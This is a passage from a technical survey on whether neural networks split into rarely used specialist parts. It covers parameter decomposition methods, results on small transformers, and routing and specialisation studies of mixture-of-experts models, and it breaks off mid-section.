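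*Toy Models of Superposition* describes a small network that represents five features in two dimensions and whose weights split cleanly into specialist components. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, and each feature uses only its own column. The matrix is therefore the sum of five components, each with one of the columns and zeros everywhere else. If only the third feature is active, removing the other four components hardly changes the output. A search for specialist neurons would find none, because both neurons serve all five features.

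### From attributions to random removal

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters. It then runs the network with only the *k* highest-scoring components and adjusts them to match the original network's output. Two more losses keep the components' sum close to the original weights and penalise components that span more directions or layers than necessary.

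In the five-feature network, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11 percent too short. A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that had learned to compute $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions, twice as many as there were neurons. Removing half the components had little effect as long as the ones for the active inputs stayed. However, some components also partly computed a second function.

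Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decomposed gradients instead of weights. For each input $x$, they took the output $y_r$ for another, randomly chosen input and computed

$$\nabla_W D\bigl(f(x,W),\,y_r\bigr)$$

where $f(x,W)$ is the output of the network with weights $W$ and $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are. This gradient shows which changes to the weights would move the output towards or away from $y_r$. If a change has no effect, the input doesn't use that part of the weights. The method then learns a set of directions in weight space, a few of which are enough to rebuild the gradient for any input.

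In the five-feature network, the method found one direction per feature, and moving the weights along a direction mainly affected inputs containing that feature. The rebuilt gradients had an error of 19 percent, which Chrisman and colleagues link to interference between features that are active together. But gradients describe only the effects of small changes to the weights, and the directions don't have to sum to the network's weights.

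The attribution-based method was too expensive for large networks, because each component needs as many numbers as the whole network. It also requires a good guess for *k*, and gradients are often poor estimates of what matters. In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. They split each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one pieces:

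$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece measures how well the input matches the list $v_c$, multiplies the list $u_c$ by the result, and adds that to the output. If $v_c$ is (3, 0), $u_c$ is (1, 2) and the input is (2, 5), the match is 6 and the piece adds (6, 12). There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows superposition. A learned function, rather than gradients, predicts which pieces each input needs, and training checks the predictions by removing random amounts of the remaining pieces. The method recovered the known parts of several toy networks, including two that the earlier method could hardly decompose.

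Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied a modified version of the method to GPT-2 small, using two sentences stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active pieces. Suppressing one piece active on "Woods" made "golf" much less likely, and suppressing two active on Bryant's first and last names did the same for "basketball". Each suppression had little effect on the other sentence. These pieces look like the narrow specialists that the mixture claim predicts, but two sentences put few constraints on a decomposition, and the pieces could have other uses in ordinary text.

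### Why removing all the unused parts at once is too weak a test

Suppose a network outputs 5 on some input. Component A adds 3, component B subtracts 3, and the other components contribute 5. Removing A and B together leaves the output at 5, so a researcher who removes all the supposedly unused components at once will conclude that neither matters. But removing only A changes the output to 2, and removing only B changes it to 8. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count both as important on this input.

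The weak test also accepts decompositions that have nothing to do with how the network works. For example, a network with a single weight of 2 and three training inputs can be split into a component of 2 for each input and a fourth component of −4, which sum to 2. On each input, that input's own component gives the right output by itself. The network now seems to contain three specialists, each used on a third of the inputs, although it has only one weight and does the same thing every time. Leaving a second specialist switched on doubles the output, which shows that the decomposition is artificial.

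Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same trick for networks of any size, where it produces a giant lookup table of the training data. Without the third aim, anyone could construct as many rarely used specialists as they liked.

### Masks and losses

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, gives every piece $c$ an importance $g_{t,c}$ between 0 and 1 on every token $t$. A separate network, the causal importance function, predicts these values from the original model's activity. A piece with importance 1 has to stay, and one with importance 0 should be removable. The method multiplies each piece by

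$$m_{t,c}=g_{t,c}+(1-g_{t,c})\,r_{t,c},\qquad 0\le r_{t,c}\le 1$$

and adds up the results to get the masked weights $W'(r)$. If the importance is 0.2, the multiplier can be anything from 0.2 to 1. The leftover $\Delta=W-\sum_c u_cv_c^{\top}$ counts as an extra component, so the sum is always exact. Its importance is always zero, so it too should be removable.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses. In the table, $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the masked model's predicted probabilities are from the original model's. $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $s_c=\sum_t g_{t,c}^{\,p}$ is roughly the number of tokens on which piece $c$ matters.

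| Loss | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | $D(f(x;W),f(x;W'(r)))$ with random $r$ | The output survives typical removals |
| Adversarial removal | $\max_r D(f(x;W),f(x;W'(r)))$ | The output survives the worst removals |
| Importance | $\frac1N\sum_c s_c$ | Few pieces matter on each token |
| Frequency | $\frac1N\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$ | Each piece does one job |
| Leftover | Mean square of the entries of $\Delta$ | The pieces account for the weights |

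Checking every possible $r$ would take too long, so the adversarial loss uses gradients to search for values that do the most damage. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings $s_c$ closer to a simple count.

The frequency loss affects how to interpret rare use, because it favors rarity for its own sake. A piece that matters on 1,000 tokens adds 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,967, to the sum, while two pieces that matter on 500 tokens each add only about 8,969 together. This difference is meant to separate unrelated jobs that happen to share one piece, but only the two removal losses prevent the method from also splitting a general mechanism into artificially rare parts.

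### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 were live at the end, meaning their average importance was above one in a million.

| Layer | Live pieces | Pieces needed per token | Share of live pieces |
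|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

A token therefore needs 8.5 pieces per matrix on average, even though these matrices can have a rank of up to 768. This strongly supports sparse use in both attention and MLP layers.

The number of live pieces also stayed about the same when the researchers changed how many were available. Runs with half, twice and four times as many pieces as the standard run each had between 6,500 and 7,000 that were active at least once per million tokens. In comparable methods that decompose activity, by contrast, larger dictionaries kept producing more live entries.

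The figure of 205 doesn't include the computation required to identify *which* 205 pieces a token needs. Based on its published dimensions, the causal importance function has about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to split. It also takes the whole text as input, including later tokens that the model doesn't yet have access to. The function is only used to measure the model, but the dense model has no comparable router.

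### How "princess" leads to "her"

In one case, Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. They again used adversarial removal to search for the pieces that matter for this prediction, and 150 remained.

Two pathways contributed most. In the first, two pieces in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess". Attention pieces in the fourth layer then carry the word's gender to the position of "lost", where another piece raises the probability of "her". Removing that last piece from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". The second pathway starts from "lost" and uses pieces in the third layer's MLP that respond to verbs and make a pronoun more likely as the next word.

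When the researchers repeated the search without random or adversarial removal, only six pieces remained, nearly all from the same two pathways. Those six alone predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. They are not the whole mechanism, because they don't suppress the parts of the network that make other words more likely. When an adversarial search chose which of the other pieces to switch back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

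Bushnaq and colleagues believe this problem affects much of the research that uses masks to find subnetworks. If so, a small subnetwork found with a mask may perform a function well even though far more of the network normally takes part in that function.

The corresponding search for "The prince lost his" kept 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 kept for the princess prompt, at the same positions. The two predictions thus use mostly the same pieces, and those that differ include the ones that carry gender. Even the larger set for "her" is incomplete, since adversarial removal lowers the probability of "her" to 0.443.

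### What the needed pieces leave out

If the decomposition were perfect, running only the needed pieces would give the same predictions as the full model. The table shows how far the decomposition falls short of this. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss as the needed pieces alone.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of training compute |
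|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the needed pieces, the model thus performs as well as it did after roughly a tenth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an SAE with 16 million entries recovered 10 percent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, while their pieces replace every layer. But models of different sizes are hard to compare on this measure.

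The shortfall is a particular problem for the condition of rare use. If language models learn common skills first, as in the quantization model, a model that performs like an early training checkpoint may mainly lack rare skills. However, two models with equal loss may still have different abilities.

Adversarial removal does more damage the longer the search runs. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces makes the predictions far worse than that, so the decomposition fails the third aim in its strict form.

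### How much robustness to ask for

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the strict form is the wrong target. In a network with superposition, mechanisms that aren't used on an input still add a little noise, which normally mostly cancels out. Suppose 10,000 unused mechanisms each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random. Their total is typically around 1 in either direction. An adversary who removes all the negative ones leaves a total of about 50, which changes the output drastically even though none of the mechanisms was doing anything useful.

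For this reason, they make the adversary in their evaluation use the same removals for a whole batch, so that it has to find systematic flaws instead of tuning the removals to the noise in one text. They also suggest treating a decomposition as good enough if it survives the removals that someone studying or editing the model might realistically make.

The argument is a convincing reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't justify the measured failure. Each batch contained 128 texts, so the removals that pushed the divergence above 25 damaged the output on many inputs at once. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much better robustness is possible, and they say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much is necessary. Until there is an agreed threshold, the 2.1 percent figure depends on how hard the adversary searched during training.

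### Are the pieces specialists?

Some pieces behave like specialists. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing two MLP pieces lowers this to 0.046, but the model still predicts some other closing symbol, so the two pieces seem to specify which kind of bracket to use.

Six pieces in one MLP matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon and little else. They stay inactive when a colon appears in ordinary text, which makes them good candidates for rarely used specialists. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote one of them so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. But they chose this example because the pieces were unusually clean, and fine-tuning with LoRA on 947 examples caused fewer side effects than their edit.

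Other pieces are general-purpose. Two attention pieces that help the model attend to the preceding tokens matter on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens. One of the pieces that respond to "princess" also responds to unrelated scientific text.

A rank-one piece is also very small. It reads one direction and writes one direction within a single matrix, so it is closer to a single neuron than to a subnetwork. To find larger parts, Bushnaq and colleagues merged pieces that tend to matter on the same tokens, by minimising

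$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}n_i\bigl(\log_2 k+\alpha R_i\bigr)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $n_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ matters, $R_i$ is the number of pieces in it and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for large groups. A group matters whenever any of its pieces does. Merging two pieces that always matter together saves the cost of listing them separately, while merging two that seldom do means including an irrelevant piece most of the time. With 10,000 pieces and $\alpha$ set to 10, two equally common pieces should merge if each matters on more than about 60 percent of the tokens where the other does.

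The procedure produced some sensible groups, such as one for opening angle brackets that joins pieces from the second and third layers. But the researchers rarely used the groups in their analysis and did not tune $\alpha$ carefully. The procedure also compares pieces only at the same token, so it can't join the two halves of a mechanism that moves information from one token to another. It is therefore still unclear whether the pieces form specialist subnetworks.

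The pieces vary from run to run. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each rank-one piece with the most similar piece from a run with a different random seed. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match and untrained pieces score 0.01. Grouping the pieces raised the average only to 0.32. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. In that case, "the bracket specialist" would come from only one of several ways to divide the weights, which would weaken the evidence for stable grouping.

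The method also counts a piece as live only if it matters on at least one token in a million. The least active pieces fired too rarely for the automatic labelling to describe them.

### Attempts on larger models

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that these demonstrations reach only about 100 million parameters. In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai tried the adversarial method on larger models in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposing one matrix in each. To test whether the pieces had recognisable functions, they showed a language model four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, then asked it to find the odd one out, which guessing would do 20 percent of the time.

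They also removed the pieces that most affected a chosen SAE feature and measured how much that feature changed relative to the others. In the table, an edit score of 1 means removing these pieces was no more precise than removing random ones.

| Model | Odd one out, adversarial method | Odd one out, Cao's method | Edit score, adversarial method | Edit score, Cao's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
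| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, the adversarial method's pieces were no more coherent than chance. Cao and colleagues argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't determine which one the model uses, which fits the different results from different random seeds. They also attribute the poor result to the training signal having to pass back through many layers from the model's final output.

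These results raise serious doubts about whether the method works at larger scale, but they don't refute the findings from the four-layer model. Cao and colleagues trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens, whereas the original run used about 13 billion, and the adversarial method usually needs careful tuning for each new model. They also compared it with their own method, which the edit score somewhat favours because the score measures changes in SAE features and their method builds its components around similar features.

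Cao and colleagues train a sparse encoder on the model's activity and let each feature switch one rank-one component on or off. Together, the components have to reproduce the original matrix's output on real text. Cao and colleagues left out the adversarial method's extra losses on the weights and on removal because these had mixed or negative effects. As a result, the components don't have to add up to the original weights or keep working when arbitrary combinations of them are removed. They are easier to interpret, and the method works in a model with 8 billion parameters, but like Boix-Adsera's experts, the components reproduce the dense weights' output without dividing the weights themselves.

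## What experts do in models built with them

The methods so far have had to find the parts of a dense network before testing them. In an MoE language model, the developers fix the parts in advance, and the router's choices show when each one runs. If these experts turned out to be rarely used specialists, it would be more plausible that dense networks develop something similar without being designed to. However, developers train MoE models to use all their experts about equally, which complicates the comparison.

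### Why developers want equal use

As Shazeer and colleagues found, a router left to itself favours a few experts. This slows the model down, because developers often place experts on different chips and the busy ones hold up the rest. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training minimises along with the prediction errors. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write it as

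$$L_{\text{balance}}=n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_iP_i$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of routing choices that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. If four experts share the work equally, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 0.25 and the penalty is 1. If one expert's shares are 0.7 and the others' are 0.1, the penalty is 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08.

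Load balancing works against the condition of rare use. In a model that runs 8 of 64 experts on each token, perfect balance means that every expert runs on 12.5 percent of tokens. A single idle expert raises the total penalty only from 1 to about 1.016, but the penalty still nudges that expert's scores upwards on ordinary tokens. Balancing therefore discourages rare specialists without forbidding them. The model can still learn rare functions, but it will tend to put them in experts that also do a lot of other work.

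Balancing can also discourage specialisation by subject, depending on how many texts it covers at once. Many training programs compute $f_i$ separately on each chip, which may hold only a few texts. Suppose there are two experts, and the router confidently sends all of a piece of code to the first and all of a piece of prose to the second. The penalty is 1, the lowest possible, if it is computed over both texts together, but 2, the highest possible, if it is computed for each text separately and then averaged.

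Qiu and colleagues trained models both ways. When balancing covered only a few texts, the models used most experts at similar rates for code, mathematics and literature. When it covered the whole training batch, the models used some experts much more than others for a given subject. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, balancing over 512 texts instead of 4 also lowered perplexity from 8.17 to 8.04. Balancing over a small random sample of tokens from the whole batch worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the variety of texts rather than the number of tokens.

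Newer models leave more room for specialists. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances expert use over the whole batch, and DeepSeek-V3 replaces the penalty with adjustable terms added to the experts' scores. But balancing over more text mainly helps subjects common enough to supply an expert's full share of tokens. In *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages and gave each language an equal share of the data so that balancing would not conflict with specialisation.

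The researchers measured each expert's purity, the share of its language-specific tokens that came from its most frequent language. Weaker balancing made the experts purer but their workloads less equal. In another test, they reserved four of the 32 experts for each language. The model predicted text better than with any learned router they tried when they did this only for the half of the tokens most clearly tied to a language, but it did worse when they did it for all tokens. Language specialists were evidently useful for some tokens, but ordinary training didn't fully produce them. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports a similar gap, in which experts clearly matched tasks only when the loss explicitly rewarded it.

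### Syntax before subject in Mixtral

Early evidence came from Mixtral 8x7B, a model released in December 2023 with eight experts per layer, two of which run on each token. Its developers saw no obvious relation between a text's topic and the experts that processed it, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde recount in *RouterInterp* (2026). Routing followed syntax and individual tokens more than topic.

But Mixtral may be a poor guide to other models. Qiu and colleagues attribute the result partly to balancing over too few texts. Mixtral's experts may also have started as copies of a single dense layer. Lo and colleagues compared their weights with those of Mistral 7B, a dense model with layers of the same size. The experts' cosine similarity was about 0.6 to the dense layer and mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 to each other. If each expert were the dense layer plus independent changes, the similarity between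 experts would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is in that range. In DeepSeekMoE, which was trained from scratch, the experts' weights have almost no similarity to each other.

### Standing committees

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Illusion of Specialization* that MoE models rely on the same few experts whatever the subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and recorded the weights the router gave each expert in three models. For each layer and domain, they averaged each expert's weight over the questions and listed the top $k$ experts, where $k$ is the number the model runs on each token. They compared the lists of two domains by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78.

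To measure concentration, they averaged each expert's weight over all domains, giving $c_1,\dots,c_n$, and computed the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

$$\mathrm{Gini}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|c_i-c_j|}{2n\sum_i c_i}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all experts have equal weight and 0.75 if one of four experts has all the weight. For reference, the table also gives the approximate Jaccard similarity of two random lists and the Gini coefficient if exactly $k$ experts shared all the weight equally.

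| Model | Experts run per token | Jaccard | Jaccard, random lists | Gini | Gini, $k$ equal experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The Jaccard values are striking because two domains typically share all, or all but one, of their top experts. The Gini values are less informative than they seem, because they are barely above what any fixed set of $k$ experts would produce. They are high mostly because these models run so few experts. They do confirm that the set hardly changes between questions, since otherwise the average weights would even out.

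Wang, Xu and colleagues call the most consistently high-ranking experts in a layer its standing committee. Committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5 percent of the routing weight. This concentration can be compatible with load balancing because the researchers generally read the router's weights only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end in much the same way whatever their subject, so a router can send those endings to the same few experts and still distribute the other tokens of each question evenly.

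A theoretical result explains why similar endings would lead to the same experts. The router multiplies a token's vector $h$ by a matrix $P$ to get the experts' scores, so for any two tokens

$$\lVert Ph_1-Ph_2\rVert\le\lVert P\rVert\,\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert$$

and tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove a tighter version that concentrates on the directions in which real text varies most. They also show, in a simplified model, that the balancing loss teaches the router to ignore whatever all tokens have in common. A committee that relied on something common to every token should therefore not last, but one that relies on what the *last* tokens have in common can.

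Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web texts in ten languages. They again found small committees, but made up of mostly different experts. The committees for the two kinds of text share one expert in eight of the 14 reported layers and none in the other six. This overlap is larger than chance would produce, but too small to be a fixed core that serves all inputs. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found that unrelated prompts can activate nearly identical experts while the model processes them, but different experts once it starts generating text.

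Wang, Xu and colleagues switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the layers they highlight, the share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent, and the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3 percent to at least 36 percent. The committees clearly matter for answering, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with removing other experts that the model uses equally often.

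### Superposed specialisation

Subjects such as biology may be too broad to reveal what experts do. Lasy and colleagues instead used SAE features, which are much narrower. For each expert in two models, they found the 20 features that best predict whether the router selects that expert. A language model described each feature, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 groups.

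If an expert had a single domain, all 20 of its features should fall into one cluster. If the features were spread at random over 50 clusters of equal size, they would fall into $50\,(1-(49/50)^{20})$, or about 16.6, clusters on average. The measured averages were 11.3 clusters per expert in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE. One expert responded to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and spices and herbs. Lasy and colleagues use the term superposed specialisation for an expert serving many narrow, largely unrelated functions.

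The reference values of 1 and 16.6 are both too extreme. An expert that specializes in medicine could score well above 1, because its features for anatomy, diseases and procedures might fall in separate clusters. The chance value is 16.6 only if the clusters are equal in size, and is lower otherwise. It would be about 14.4 if ten of the 50 clusters held 60 percent of the features. Shuffling the actual features among the experts would give a better baseline. Still, 11 clusters per expert is hard to reconcile with a neat division by subject.

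Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that an expert can handle functions that rarely occur together, such as code and cooking, with little interference between them. This extends the argument of *Toy Models of Superposition* from features to experts, and it fits the finding that an active expert uses only some of its neurons on each token.

The other explanation is load balancing. If the router has to spread the tokens of a few similar texts over all the experts, each expert receives some code, some medicine and some of everything else.

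Which explanation is right matters for the mixture claim, because dense networks have interference but no load balancing. The models that Qiu and colleagues trained could help settle this. If balancing over a few texts causes the mixing, experts should cover fewer clusters in the models balanced over the whole batch.

### Cleaner neurons and narrow operations

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared MoE and dense models more directly. They studied 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they picked the $k$ neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without it, then trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from those neurons alone. If the classifier works well with $k=1$, a single neuron tracks the concept.

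Classifiers that used one neuron often did almost as well as possible in MoE models but much worse in dense ones. Letting them use up to 64 neurons narrowed the gap. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, had cleaner neurons than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses 7 billion. Mixtral runs a quarter of its experts on each token, and its neurons were less clean than those of models that run a smaller share.

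However, the test favours MoE models in two ways. First, Herbst and colleagues kept only the best result for each concept, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, whereas a dense model has only one MLP per layer. Second, they tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. If an expert receives mostly computer code, one neuron may be enough to recognise a concept within code, even if that neuron also responds to other things in prose. A fairer comparison would filter the dense model's tokens in the same way.

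To describe whole experts, they then collected the texts on which each expert added most to the model's running result, had a language model write a one-sentence label, and had another model judge which new texts fitted it. Most experts scored above 0.8 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of the judge's positive answers that were right with the share of the expert's texts that the judge found. The labels were narrow. In OLMoE, one late expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes the rules of role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iranian administrative geography.

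These experts look like the rarely used specialists that the mixture claim describes, but their labels can't cover everything they do. If Qwen3-30B-A3B spread its work evenly, each expert would process about 6 percent of tokens, far more than the share of ordinary text that concerns Iranian geography. When Lasy and colleagues tested the same labelling method on a random sample of texts with stricter judging, it scored only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because Herbst's test had equal numbers of positive and negative texts. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67 on that test, compared with 0.26 on the stricter one. The two results are compatible if an expert's strongest contributions are narrow while its usual contributions are varied.

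Herbst and colleagues also wrote sentences to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. The matching expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the target word. Since only eight experts run on each token, this mainly shows that the label predicted when the router would choose the expert. The router left an expert out 80 percent of the time on sentences written for other experts, but a balanced router would leave out any given expert 87.5 percent of the time.

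In their last analysis, they sorted the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In OLMoE's late layers, the difference rose sharply and was much larger for the 5,000 fine clusters than for the 10 broad ones. Finer clusters tend to give higher scores on this measure anyway, but that doesn't explain the rise with depth, which supports the view that late experts perform precise operations rather than cover whole subjects.

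### Experts that one language needs

The clearest evidence that experts have separable functions comes from studying languages. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked for experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that the router selects much more often for one language than for others. Early and late layers had more of these language-exclusive experts than middle layers. The researchers then blocked one language's exclusive experts and tested the model on maths problems in eight languages.

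| Language | Normal accuracy | Early experts blocked | Middle experts blocked | Late experts blocked | Average change in other languages, early experts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% | −1.6 points |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% | −2.7 points |
| German | 88.8% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 90.4% | −1.3 points |
| Chinese | 90.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 87.6% | −1.3 points |
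| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.4% | −1.5 points |

Blocking the early Swahili experts nearly destroyed the model's ability in Swahili and hardly affected the other languages. Blocking the Bengali experts had a similar but weaker effect, and together these results are a double dissociation. Chen and colleagues found that English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts, but blocking the early English ones harmed other languages slightly more than it harmed English.

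Swahili is rare in the training data, so its experts come close to the rarely used specialists that the mixture claim describes. But "exclusive" is misleading, because Chen and colleagues compared how often the router selects an expert within each language, regardless of how common that language is. Suppose the router selects an expert for 40 percent of Swahili tokens and 1 percent of the tokens in each of nine other languages. On equal samples from the ten languages, 82 percent of the tokens the expert processed would be Swahili. If only one training token in 1,000 was Swahili, 96 percent of the tokens it processed in training would be in other languages.

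An expert can be essential for a rare language yet activate mostly on other inputs. Lasy and colleagues make this point about language experts in general and about experts whose removal disables a model's safety refusals.

### Tokens sent to the wrong experts

Routing records show which experts a model uses, but other experts might help more. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on correct solutions to hard maths problems. For each token, they took the 32 experts with the highest router scores in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and drew 32 alternative sets of eight from them. They ran each set in place of the router's choice and recorded the probability the model gave to the next token of the correct solution.

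They divided the tokens into three groups by average probability under the alternative sets: confident (above 90 percent), ambiguous (above 50 and up to 90 percent), and fragile (50 percent or below).

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best of the 33 sets | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
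| Router's choice was the best set | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The 20-point gap on fragile tokens overstates the problem, because the researchers used the right answer to pick the best set. The best of 33 sets would beat the router's choice even if the sets differed only by chance. The rankings are more informative. On fragile tokens, the router's choice was among the ten best sets 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 30.3 percent for a random pick. So on the tokens where the choice matters most, the router chooses among its top 32 experts little better than chance. Yoon and colleagues found the same general pattern in three other models.

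They trace it to how the router learns. If $s_j$ is the router's score for expert $j$, $g_j$ is the expert's weight in the layer's output $h$, and $C$ is the prediction error, then for a selected expert

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j}=g_j\,\nabla_h C\cdot\bigl(E_j(x)-h\bigr)$$

Training raises a selected expert's router score if more of that expert's output would reduce the error. If the router did not select an expert, the slope of the error with respect to its score is zero, because its output never entered the calculation. The load-balancing loss may make the router try that expert more often, but it contains no information about which tokens the expert would help with.

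Yoon and colleagues then retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001 percent of the model's parameters, so that it more often selected the sets of experts that had worked better. After this change, the model solved slightly more competition problems when given several attempts. Some experts that the router had not selected therefore already had useful abilities, so an expert may be able to do more than routing records show.

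### What carries over to dense networks

Few experts in MoE models are rarely used, but that isn't evidence that dense networks lack rarely used parts. Dense networks are trained without load balancing, so nothing pushes a neuron that matters once in a million tokens to do more. An MoE layer must also fit thousands of functions into perhaps 64 or 128 experts of equal size, so unrelated functions may share an expert because there are too few, whereas a group of neurons in a dense layer can be any size. Making experts smaller doesn't guarantee clean specialists, though. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, built a small model with 8,192 single-neuron experts and judged only about 15 percent of them to be clear specialists.

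Dense networks and mixture-of-experts models are most alike in how they select which parts to activate, since a dense neuron's incoming weights work much like the router's weights for an expert. The limit on how differently a router can treat similar tokens therefore applies to neurons too. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that specialisation comes from how a model arranges its token vectors, not from the router. If so, dense networks could have similar selectivity without a router. This would explain why the active neurons change with the input, but it would not show whether they form groups with separable functions.

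A mixture-of-experts router gets no feedback on the experts it doesn't select for a token. Similarly, when a neuron in a dense ReLU network is inactive on a token, its weights get no gradient from that token. But dense networks don't fix the number of active neurons, so one neuron can become active without displacing another.

The probing results of Herbst and colleagues are evidence against the idea that dense networks contain implicit specialists. If the results hold up, dense networks have fewer neurons dedicated to a single concept than MoE models do, and sparse routing itself may produce much of the specialisation found in experts. The results count more against specialist neurons in dense networks than against specialist subspaces, which the probing did not cover.

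## Training experiments that produce separate modules

The design of a dense network allows it to divide into specialists. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* proves that a one-layer transformer can store many sets of facts so that each set needs only a small circuit. For 100 sets of fewer than 50 facts, each set with its own ten-word sentence pattern, the construction needs at most 6,000 MLP neurons, of which any one set needs at most 60. But the proof uses hand-picked weights, so it doesn't show that training would find them.

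Researchers can study what structure ordinary training produces by changing how a network is trained. If modules appear only when training is modified to encourage them, ordinary training probably doesn't encourage them enough. If a slight modification is enough, ordinary training probably comes close to producing them. Researchers also have to run the same test on an ordinary network, because the modified training may create modules that ordinary networks don't have.

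### Groups of neurons that compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, trained image classifiers with a layer of 512 neurons divided into a few groups, usually four. For each image, the layer keeps the group with the longest activation vector and sets the others to zero, during both training and inference. It therefore behaves like an MoE layer without a separate router.

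An extra loss shapes the competition. It converts the energies into shares and compares two entropies:

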